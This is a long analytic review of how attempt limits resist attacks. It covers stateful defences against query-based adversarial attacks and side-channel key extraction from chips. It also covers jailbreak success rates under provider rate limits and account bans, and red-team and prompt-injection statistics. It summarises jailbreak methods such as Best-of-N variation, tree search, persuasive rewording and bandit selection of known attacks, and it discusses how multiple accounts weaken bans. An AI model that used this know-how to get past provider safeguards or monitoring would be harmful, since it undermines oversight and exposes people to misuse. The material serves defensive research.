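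Later work confirms that Blacklight is no longer enough. Liu and colleagues added random variation to DPAttack's queries, and Blacklight detected none of the resulting attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that a modified version of the Boundary Attack, the oldest attack in the first table, also evaded Blacklight.

Newer defences look for patterns across a series of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and checks whether the resulting chain looks like an attack. It performed much better than older defences, including against the method of Feng and colleagues. That is encouraging, but Blacklight had also resisted the adaptive attacks its own developers tried. A more convincing test would be an attack that outsiders design to defeat the new defence.

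Defences that compare queries cannot help if the attacker prepares the image entirely on a substitute model and submits only the finished version, because there is no earlier query to compare it with. Such attacks succeed less often than attacks that query the target repeatedly. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with a classifier trained to resist them.

Stricter matching also catches more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how many attacks a broad class of these defences can detect at a given rate of false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* points out that a security camera sending one still after another can look like an attack. The problem is greater for language models, because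 their honest users often send similar requests. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) notes that a defence for these models must therefore also judge whether a group of similar queries is harmful.

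## Measurement limits in testing cryptographic chips

Bank cards, passports and car keys contain chips that hold a secret key and use it to prove they are genuine. The key never leaves the chip, and it has too many possible values for anyone to guess. But the chip's power use and radio emissions change slightly with the data it is processing, so someone who measures them can learn a little about the key each time the chip uses it. This is called a *side-channel attack*, and the measurements recorded during one computation are called a *trace*.

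Each trace is equivalent to one attempt. The chip can count how often it uses a key, but it can't detect whether anyone is recording. An attack also produces no equivalent of a wrong password, so a limit on traces has to limit all use of the key, including legitimate use.

### How traces add up to a key

The usual target in research is AES-128, a widely used cipher with a 16-byte key. Early in the computation, the chip combines each key byte with one byte of the input and looks up the result in a fixed table. An attacker who knows the input can work out what the table would return for each of the 256 possible values of that key byte, then check which output best fits the trace. Noise usually hides the answer in a single trace, so the attacker gives each possible byte k a score that adds up the evidence from n traces:

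score(k) = log P(trace 1 | k) + log P(trace 2 | k) + … + log P(trace n | k),

where P(trace | k) is the probability of that trace if the key byte is k. With enough traces, the right byte gets the highest score. The attacker repeats this for all 16 bytes, which means comparing 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸ keys.

These probabilities depend on a *leakage model*, an assumption about which property of the data affects the trace. The Hamming-weight model uses only the number of ones in a byte, while the identity model treats each of the byte's 256 possible values separately.

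An attacker can estimate the probabilities by practising on a copy of the chip with a known key. In a *template attack*, they record many traces on the copy and calculate the average trace and its typical variation for each value. They can instead train a neural network to predict the value from the trace.

Chip designers respond with *masking*, which splits each sensitive value into random shares, such as a random number and the value combined with that number. Neither share alone reveals anything about the value, so the attacker must combine the leaks from both. Shuffling the order of operations and adding random delays make each leak harder to find in the trace.

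### Fixed trace counts in test standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 17825 specifies how laboratories should test cryptographic devices for side channels. The 2016 edition relied on a statistical test that, in its basic form, compares traces of a chip processing one fixed input with traces of it processing random inputs. The device fails if the average traces differ significantly at the same point in two separate runs of the test. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, by Whitnall and Oswald, lists the resources the 2016 edition allowed at the two highest security levels.

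| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum recording time per test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum recording time overall | 72 hours | 288 hours |

Whitnall and Oswald object that the test method came with no analysis of how small a leak it could detect. They use a standard formula for the number of traces a test needs:

N = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here d is the size of the leak, or the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the measurements. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed leaks. Detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many traces. With the standard's 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detecting a very small leak (d = 0.01) requires about 314,000 traces.

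Whitnall and Oswald read the standard to mean that each of the two runs at level 4 has 100,000 traces, half of them with the fixed input. By the same formula, one run would detect that leak at a given point in the trace about 35% of the time, and both runs would detect it about 12% of the time.

The test can also fail a chip that has no leak. On such a chip, the two runs would show the same false leak at about 1 point in 800. With 1,000 independent points tested, the chip would have about a 71% chance of failing.

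Extra traces don't help if the test can't detect the kind of leak the chip has. The 2016 test compares averages at one moment at a time, and masking is meant to keep those averages equal. The standard did not include tests for leaks that appear only when measurements from different moments are combined. Comparing averages can miss other leaks too. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) reports that a different statistical test found persistent leaks from about 20,000 traces per group, while the usual test stayed near its threshold even at 25,000. The chip in that study was running a neural network rather than a cipher, but tests on averages still dominate evaluations of cryptographic chips, according to *The Price of Peeking* (2026).

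The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), updates the test methods. According to the standard, they provide only "low to medium" assurance, which hardly increases beyond a certain number of traces, and attackers with more resources may still succeed against a device that has passed. ISO/IEC's final draft of that edition (2023) covers template attacks in a non-binding annex on "emerging attacks", although researchers have used them for about two decades. In the United States, NIST's validation programme replaces the international list of approved test metrics with its own, as Schaffer (2020) explains in *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*.

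### Rating attacks by effort

European smartcard certification rates the effort an attack takes. The rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Laboratories give an attack points for time, expertise, equipment and other factors. They score it once for identification, which means developing the attack and showing that it works, and again for exploitation, which means repeating it on another device by following a script.

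Suppose an expert takes three weeks to develop an attack with specialised equipment. That earns 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. Someone less skilled then follows the script with similar equipment, which earns 2 points for expertise and 4 for equipment. If recording the traces takes this person three weeks, time adds 6 points and the total is 23. If the attack needs so few traces that it takes less than an hour, time adds nothing and the total is 17. (This leaves out any points for practice devices with known keys.)

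On the scale in slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a score of 23 means the chip resists attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential, and 17 means it resists only those with "basic" potential. The highest rating starts at 31. An attack that needs fewer traces can therefore lower a chip's rating even if it is just as hard to develop. ENISA's rules also count specialised software only once, in the identification phase, so a trained neural network would presumably add nothing to the exploitation score.

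The value of a key also depends on how long it stays in use. In one of ENISA's examples, an operator deactivates a lost card's individual keys within days, so an attack that takes a week is useless. But if the card holds a key that the whole system shares, even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile.

### How deep learning changed the counts

*Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (Prouff, Strullu and colleagues, 2018) introduced ASCAD, a public collection of traces for comparing attacks. The traces come from a simple 8-bit chip running AES-128 with masking (*Playing with blocks*, 2022). The fixed-key version has 50,000 traces for practice and 10,000 for the attack.

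The table shows how many attack traces it took to recover the third key byte, with no random delays. The figures for 2018 and 2020 come from *Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures* (Zaid, Bossuet and colleagues, 2020), and the last two from *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (Gammell and Roy, 2026). The template attack and the networks of 2018, 2020 and 2026 use the identity model.

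| Attack | Year | Part of each recording used | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template attack | 2018 | 700 points | 450 |
| Early neural network | 2018 | 700 points | 1,146 |
| Smaller neural network | 2020 | 700 points | 191 |
| EstraNet, a specialised transformer | 2024 | A longer section | 13 |
| Standard transformer | 2026 | All of it | 1.004 |

The early network did worse than the template attack, but the 2020 network, using the same 700 points, needed 2.4 times fewer traces. Its advantage was much larger when random delays shifted the traces by up to 50 points, since the template attack needed 4,900 traces and the network 244. The delays affected the template attack more because a template models each leak at a fixed position, while a network can learn to recognise the leak wherever it occurs.

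The drop from 191 traces to one is harder to attribute to a single cause. The 700 points are about 1% of the recording, so the later networks had more information in each trace as well as better methods. Gammell and Roy also caution that their comparison doesn't equalise computing power or tuning, though their network trained in less than four hours on one graphics processor. On a second version of ASCAD, where the practice traces have random keys, their network identified the byte from a single trace 99.97% of the time.

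Recovering single bytes doesn't guarantee recovering the whole key. If a network identifies each of the key's 16 bytes 99% of the time, it recovers the whole key between 84% and 99% of the time, depending on how often the errors occur together.

Stronger protection still makes attacks harder. ASCADv2 comes from a more modern chip that uses a more complex form of masking and shuffles its operations. The attack on ASCADv2 in *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) needed about 80 traces, compared with 60 for an earlier attack with heavy preprocessing. Its network also learned to recover the masks, which requires practice traces labelled with the chip's internal random numbers. *Is it Really Broken?* (Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues, 2026) showed that a more recent record on ASCADv2 was false, because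 the network had learned nothing from the traces and had instead exploited an uneven distribution of values in the data.

No method can extract information that isn't in the traces, just as no password guesser can beat the ideal-attacker bound. A key byte contains 8 bits of information, so if each trace reveals at most 0.01 bits about it, any attacker needs at least about 800 traces. When the measurements are noisy, masking roughly multiplies the leaks from the shares together. Two shares that each leak 0.01 bits reveal about 0.0001 bits about the value, which raises the minimum to around 80,000 traces. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis* (Masure, Dumas and Prouff, 2019) proved that masking and shuffling remain sound defences against deep learning. The single-trace results on ASCAD suggest that masking hides very little on that chip because both shares leak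 so clearly.

### From the copy to the victim's chip

The transformer needs only one trace for the attack, but it must first train on tens of thousands. This suits an attacker who can buy an identical chip and record it for weeks, then needs the victim's card for only a moment. *Profiled Side-channel Analysis* describes the field's usual assumption that the attacker has an open copy of the device and can record any number of traces from it.

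Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* shows an attack that doesn't require a copy of the victim's chip. For each possible value of part of the key, the attacker trains a small network on the victim's own traces, and the network learns best for the correct value. All the training data must come from the victim's chip, so a limit on key use also limits the training. The demonstration targeted ML-KEM, a newer kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, in code that had no side-channel protection.

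The ASCAD figures probably overstate the attacker's ability, because the practice and attack traces come from the same chip. Two chips of the same model differ slightly, as do their circuit boards and the position of the measuring probe. According to *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), tests on a single device can overestimate an attack's accuracy by an order of magnitude.

Attackers can reduce this loss by practising on several devices. In *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) generated artificial traces that imitate variation between devices, without using traces from the target. Training on several real devices still worked better when the target was an identical copy, but the artificial traces gave more reliable results when the target had a different board layout and measurement set-up.

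In *Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer*, Gohr, Laus and Leander (2026) attacked elliptic-curve cryptography, which is common in digital signatures. The chips split each key into shares, and a neural network recovered complete 256-bit shares from single traces. It also worked on other datasets with little loss in performance and no retraining. This is strong evidence that the attack transfers between implementations, but transferring it to a different chip of the same model is a separate problem.

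A high limit might still be inadequate even if an attack works much less well on another chip. If an attack like the one on ASCAD needed 100 times as many traces there, it would still need only about 100.

### Fresh keys and leakage-resilient designs

If a chip replaces its key after q uses, an attacker can get at most q traces of that key. Payment cards, for example, typically derive a new session key for each transaction. But they derive it from a master key that stays the same, so the attacker can record the derivation instead.

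Leakage-resilient designs also limit the use of the keys that produce other keys. In the simplest version, the chip calculates each new key from the previous one and then erases the old one. Suppose each use reveals at most λ bits about the current key, whatever method the attacker uses. After q uses, a key that started with n bits of uncertainty still has at least about

n − qλ

bits left. With a 128-bit key, two uses and 10 bits per use, 108 bits remain, which is far too many to guess. The function that produces the next key must turn this partly exposed key into one that looks completely random.

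A chain of keys works only if the chip and the system it talks to stay synchronized, but a tree of keys avoids this requirement. The chip starts from its master key and a public random number of, say, 128 bits. At each step, the next bit of the number determines which of two fixed inputs the chip encrypts with the current key, and the output becomes the next key. No key in the tree processes more than two different inputs, so an attacker can't compare thousands of them. Deriving each session key then takes 128 cipher computations.

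These guarantees rest on physical assumptions. Data in storage must not leak while the chip isn't using it, and a leak from one step must not directly reveal later keys. The limit of λ bits must also hold if the attacker can make the chip repeat a step, because averaging 1,000 traces of the same computation reduces random noise by a factor of about 32. The tree doesn't prevent such repeats, but a chain does unless the attacker can reset the chip to an old key.

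The value of λ is the hardest assumption to check, because laboratories can only estimate it with the attacks and statistical models they have. The template attack needs 450 traces to recover a key byte from ASCAD's chip, so a designer might infer that each trace leaks 8/450, or about 0.018, bits of each key byte. Replacing the key every ten uses would then look very safe, but the 2026 transformer extracts nearly all 8 bits from the first trace. *The Price of Peeking* cites recent work on certifying how often a fixed set of attackers would succeed, but such a certificate doesn't cover a better network trained later.

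Some secrets are exposed before any limit on their use can take effect. *Avengers assemble! Supervised learning meets lattice reduction* (Fouque, Marion and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on key generation in Kyber, the scheme on which ML-KEM is based, that uses a single power trace. A chip generates each key only once, so replacing keys more often doesn't help. The protection has to make that one trace less informative.

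## Rate limits and account bans against jailbreaks

A jailbreak tries to get a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. An AI provider sees every prompt and can judge whether it looks harmful, whereas a chip can't detect whether anyone is recording it. The provider can therefore restrict suspicious attempts while leaving most other use alone.

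### What providers can limit

The simplest limit is on prompts per minute. It applies to everyone, so it has to be loose enough for busy honest customers, and it hinders only attackers who need many attempts. If a provider allows 60 prompts a minute, an attack that needs 660,000 takes about seven and a half days, while one that needs 24 takes less than half a minute.

A provider can also ban accounts that send too many prompts a classifier flags as harmful. This is closer to a password lockout, except that a classifier misses some attacks, whereas a login page detects every wrong password. Since a banned user can sign up again, the provider also needs to limit accounts per person, which it can do with identity checks.

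OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the two providers whose rules are easiest to find, explain how they ban users but not how many prompts lead to a ban. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build products on its models, says OpenAI sorts requests by risk. A company whose requests repeatedly score high gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary loss of access when suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds", but doesn't define them. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for business customers to thresholds of violations across the whole account, but doesn't give the thresholds either.

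Failed jailbreak attempts can also lead to a warning, because OpenAI lists trying to bypass its safeguards as a reason for one, alongside harmful content. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff review flagged accounts in context. This should prevent some unfair bans, but it is slower than an automatic lockout.

The companies have sensible reasons to keep their limits secret, since an attacker who knew that the tenth flag brought a ban would stop at nine. But the secrecy means nobody outside the companies can work out how likely an attacker is to succeed within those limits.

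Counting accounts per person is harder when a company resells access to thousands of users through one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but doesn't require, that such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a code for one end user, which lets OpenAI block that person without blocking the others. OpenAI also tells the companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so that part of the defence depends on each company's sign-up process.

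Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 update), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). These figures cover all kinds of violation, including signing up from an unsupported country, so they don't measure jailbreaking. They also don't show how many people were behind the accounts. Users appealed about 398,000 of the latest bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or roughly one in nine, but most banned users never appealed, so the rate of mistaken bans is unknown.

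### Why some requests hold out much longer

The formula S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ treats every target as equally hard, but harmful requests vary in difficulty. Suppose half the requests on a test list have a 10% chance of getting an answer on each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance, for an average of 5.05%. The table compares this list with one where every request has a 5.05% chance.

| Attempts per request | Broken, if all requests are equally hard | Broken, if half are easy and half are hard |
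|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two lists. By 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded on the easy half of the mixed list, and only requests a hundred times as hard remain. The success rate keeps rising, but each further gain takes many more attempts.

Real lists contain a whole range of difficulties, and this produces a pattern that researchers noticed before they had explained it. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N sampling, an attack that submits random variations of a request until one works. They found that the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts, at least roughly:

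−log S(k) ≈ a / kᵇ,

where a and b are constants that depend on the attack, the model and the judge that decides what counts as a success. When S(k) is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to 1 − S(k), the share of requests still unbroken. So the unbroken share shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from unequal targets. They assumed that each request has its own fixed chance p of breaking per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, determine its shape. The success rate is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all requests, which for a Beta distribution works out to

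S(k) = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For large k the formula simplifies to

S(k) ≈ 1 − C / kᵅ, with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

The power law comes from the requests that are hardest to jailbreak. After k attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with a chance of success per attempt below about 1 in k. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests whose chance is below a small value x is proportional to xᵅ, so with x = 1/k, the unbroken share is proportional to 1/kᵅ.

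In the same model, after i failed attempts at a request, the chance that the next one succeeds is α / (α + β + i). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, that is 9% for the first attempt, about 0.4% after 100 failures and about 0.04% after 1,000. The request's difficulty stays the same, but the chance falls because the failures are evidence that the request is one of the harder ones.

Feng and colleagues tested the prediction model on 159 harmful requests, using three attack programs against GPT-4.1-mini and a small Llama model. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the usual method. The usual method treats the share of attempts that succeeded on each request as the true rate, so if none of the 100 attempts succeeded, it predicts that none ever will. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of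 success, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail and only a 37% chance that 1,000 will.

They also found that the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations of a request did worse than a trained attack program on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random variations had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained program on 75%. A provider that allows three attempts may therefore need to worry about different attackers than one that allows 1,000.

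For random variations against that model, the share of requests still unbroken fell from 16.7% at 200 attempts to 7.4% at 1,000, which implies an α of about 0.5. With that α, lowering the limit from 1,000 attempts to 100 would reduce the success rate only from 93% to about 76%. The lower limit mainly helps with requests of medium difficulty, because the easy ones break within 100 attempts and the hardest rarely break even with 1,000.

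### Doubts about the power law

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that no single power describes the curve. In experiments on small open models, the power grew from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli proposes that the logarithm of each request's chance of success per attempt follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than in a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster.

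Feng and colleagues' own results show a similar drift. One of their attack programs left 16.4% of requests unbroken at 20 attempts, 6.7% at 50, 1.2% at 200 and 0.03% at 1,000. The implied power rises from about 1.0 between 20 and 50 attempts to 1.2 between 50 and 200 and 2.3 between 200 and 1,000. Part of the change may be due to the small number of requests, since 0.03% of 159 is much less than one request.

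A short list can make the curve depart from a power law because eventually only the hardest request is left. The unbroken share then follows (1 − p)ᵏ for that request, which falls faster than any power law. Biroli uses this to explain an earlier report by Halder and colleagues that success eventually starts to rise exponentially. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the shift to exponential came later in larger subsets, as expected if the length of the list is the cause.

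A provider that wants to know whether most requests break within 1,000 attempts can use either model. The disagreement matters when a provider is relying on a few very dangerous requests to hold out, because it then needs an accurate estimate of the small share that stays unbroken after many attempts. Biroli used up to 100 variations per request to predict results at up to 10,000. His predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. With a true share of 2%, his model would predict 2.4% and the Beta model nearly 4%.

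Under stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests withstood every attempt. If a request survives 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that any one attempt breaks it is probably below about 0.03%. But the chance could still be 0.005%, in which case 100,000 attempts would almost certainly break it. So these results suggest that a limit of a few thousand attempts would protect some requests quite well, at least against random variation, but they don't show that any request is safe from an attacker with unlimited attempts.

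Most of Biroli's experiments differed from a real attack because they added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do. However, a check with altered characters gave a similar pattern. The measured rate of harmful answers also depended heavily on the automated judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers and another flagged 0.3%. When people checked samples without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

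*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many requests never got through on models with an added defence. On one model, a defence that stopped 99.8% of attempts let through 12 of 100 requests when the attacker could try each one 100 times. Another defence stopped only 95.6% of attempts but let through 10 requests, probably because it failed repeatedly on the same few, while the first defence's rarer failures were spread across different requests. The share of attempts blocked is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

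### Attackers that react to refusals

Some attack programs vary a prompt at random and make no use of the target's refusals. Others use a second language model to read the target's reply and write a better prompt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared both kinds on recent Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests in 55 categories. The first round targeted Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a second added Fable 5.1.

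An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, and an automated scorer picked out apparent successes. Five models from five companies then judged each one, and Franco counted it as a success only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. The panel rejected many apparent successes and confirmed only 15.5% of those from one method against Opus 4.8.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Franco counts a whole search as one attack, however many prompts it sends, so the second column gives the most prompts each attack could send under the study's settings. The figure for the tree search assumes that it starts from a single prompt.

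| Attack | Most prompts per attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search that keeps the most promising prompts | 24 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 96 | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 1 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 1 | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The fixed templates succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5. Measured per search, the tree search was about 50 times as successful as the templates against Opus 4.8 and 140 times as successful against Fable 5. However, providers count prompts, and each search could use up to 24. If every search had used all 24, the success rate per prompt would be 0.36% against Opus 4.8 and 0.21% against Fable 5, only about two and six times the rate for templates. The real advantage per prompt is larger because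 many searches stopped early, but the study doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

Most successes came within the first one or two rounds of refinement. In the tree searches, the first round, which sends at most three prompts, produced a little over half of the successes: 247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals don't match the confirmed ones in the study's main results. If the Fable 5 share also holds for confirmed successes, three prompts broke roughly 2.6% of requests and the full 24 broke 5.0%, so limiting an attacker to three prompts would only about halve the risk.

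A limit on attempts can do even less to protect Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the model, succeeded 7.63% of the time, almost as often as the full tree search, and no limit can stop an attack that works on the first try. Franco used a newer attack model in the second round, which may explain part of the difference from Fable 5. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the success rate for persuasion rose eighteenfold while the rate for tree search less than doubled.

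Attacks succeeded much more often on some requests than on others, as the Beta model predicts. Across the tree-search and persuasion tests, 8.19% of all attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the rate was 45.6% for those about psychological manipulation. Attacks about exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. A single limit for all subjects will therefore be needlessly strict for some and far too loose for others.

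These percentages depend on the rule for counting a success. If all five judges had to agree, the combined rate would fall from 5.76% to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, from 2.72% to 0.82% for Fable 5 and from 8.19% to 4.11% for Fable 5.1. But the rates may also be too low, because the panel never saw successes that the automated scorer missed. Franco also didn't model providers' monitoring, so the study measures how many attempts an attacker needs but not whether a provider would allow that many.

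### What ten attempts achieve

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured success at several attempt limits. Its program attacked four open models with 50 harmful requests. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 5, and the program used the scores to guide later attempts. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could finish with modest effort, and 5 means a detailed guide that a beginner could follow.

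| Model | Score of 4 or more: 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | Score of 5: 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |

Attempt limits help most where the model already refuses well. On the strongest model, lowering the limit from 100 attempts to ten would have cut the attack success rate from 90% to 40%. The same change would have protected almost nothing on the two weakest models, because ten attempts were enough to get past their refusals on nearly every request.

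For Llama, the tenfold cut barely lowers the attacker's success rate if a score of 4 is enough, but lowers it from 90% to 36% under the stricter standard of 5. Whoever sets the limit must first decide which kind of answer it is meant to prevent.

Progress against the strongest model slowed as attempts increased, even though the program learned as it went, which should have made later attempts more productive. The program's success rate was 40% at ten attempts and 74% at 50. If every request had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have reached 92% at 50. Differences in difficulty between requests slowed progress more than learning sped it up. With only 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, so the exact shape of these curves is uncertain.

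A single judge scored all these replies, and it was the same model as the strongest target. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly sent requests without changing them. A check that looked only for refusal phrases reported 100% success, while a stricter judge reported 50% and the researchers' informal reading found about 42%. Even the lower rates are high for an attack that only repeats a request, so a ban rule shouldn't ignore a repeated prompt just because the model refused it the first time.

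An attacker who already has a large collection of published jailbreaks must instead find out which of them work on the target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treated this as a bandit problem, as Murray and Malone did when choosing between password lists. Its programs used 70 known attacks against 15 open models. For each of about 9,000 practice requests, the program picked one attack, checked whether it worked and adjusted how often it would pick that attack again. Trying all 70 on every practice request would have taken more than 600,000 queries.

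After practice, the best methods succeeded on about 97% of new requests within five attempts each, averaged over the models. They sometimes learned attacks that were hard to guess. Against gpt-oss 20B, one program succeeded 49% of the time with a single attempt per request, while an attack that did very well on most other models succeeded 6% of the time.

An attacker can practice on a different model instead of sending nine thousand queries to the live target, which would be hard to hide from a provider that bans accounts. A program that had learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version, two percentage points less than one that had learned on the larger model itself.

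The results are weaker evidence about commercial models. In a small test, choices learned on a Llama model succeeded 21% of the time on xAI's Grok. The 15 models also answered about 44% of the requests without a jailbreak, so a good part of the 97% required no skill.

### Bans and monitoring across accounts

A ban rule is an attempt limit whose value the attacker doesn't know. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

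p / (p + d − pd).

If p is 1% and d is 10%, an attacker with one account succeeds about 9% of the time. Raising d to 50% lowers this to 2%. With d at 10%, an attacker with ten accounts that are banned separately succeeds about 62% of the time. If the provider links the ten accounts and bans them all at once, the figure stays at 9%. Against an attacker with many cheap accounts, a provider can gain more by linking the accounts than by catching a larger share of individual prompts.

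Menon and Cheng (2026) point out in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that every extra call to the model gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, yet the usual success rate counts a success on the first attempt the same as one on the hundredth. They propose giving less credit to successes that took more calls. Their discount is at most 20%, so an attacker who would have been banned long before succeeding still gets at least 80% of the credit. Publishing the full curve of success rate against number of calls would be more useful, because each provider could then apply its own ban rate.

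Automated attacks can still need many queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes one by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that got past a leading filter but took about 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans. An attack like that depends on the provider judging each query by itself. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, and notes that the repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned.

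This kind of monitoring has the most evidence to use when an attack is long. If an attacker needs 660,000 queries, the provider can miss nearly all of them and still find thousands of related prompts. The early successes in Franco's tests left at most a few prompts each, and an attacker who had practised on another model might leave only one. To find those, a provider would have to compare prompts from different customers and notice, for example, that many new accounts are using the same unusual wording. OpenAI already warns that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate researchers, and a wider search for similar prompts would probably flag more of them.

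A seven-day warning period may be fair to a company with one misbehaving user, but an attacker who needs 24 prompts can finish within minutes of opening an account. For some users it suspects, OpenAI holds back the reply until additional checks are complete, and sends nothing if the checks fail. Unlike a later ban, this can stop the first successful attempt if the checks recognise it.

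## Attempt budgets in red-team tests of AI models

A provider needs to know how often an attempt succeeds before it can choose a limit. It usually learns this from a red team or a competition open to the public.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large competition of this kind. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. A *prompt injection* hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an email might contain text telling the agent to forward the user's private messages. In the competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

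A red-team result is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, the number of successes and a description of the attackers. Some developers report hours instead of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the system card for the original GPT-5 (the developer's report on the model's tests) described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers. Readers can't work out a success rate per attempt from those hours, because a tester may send one prompt in an hour or a hundred.

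### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a red team makes n attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate per attempt, p, may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, we find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

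p ≈ 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, a red team needs about 30,000 attempts without a success to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts succeed. A single success among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound on the success rate to about 1 in 6,300.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 100 attempts at that rate |
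|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

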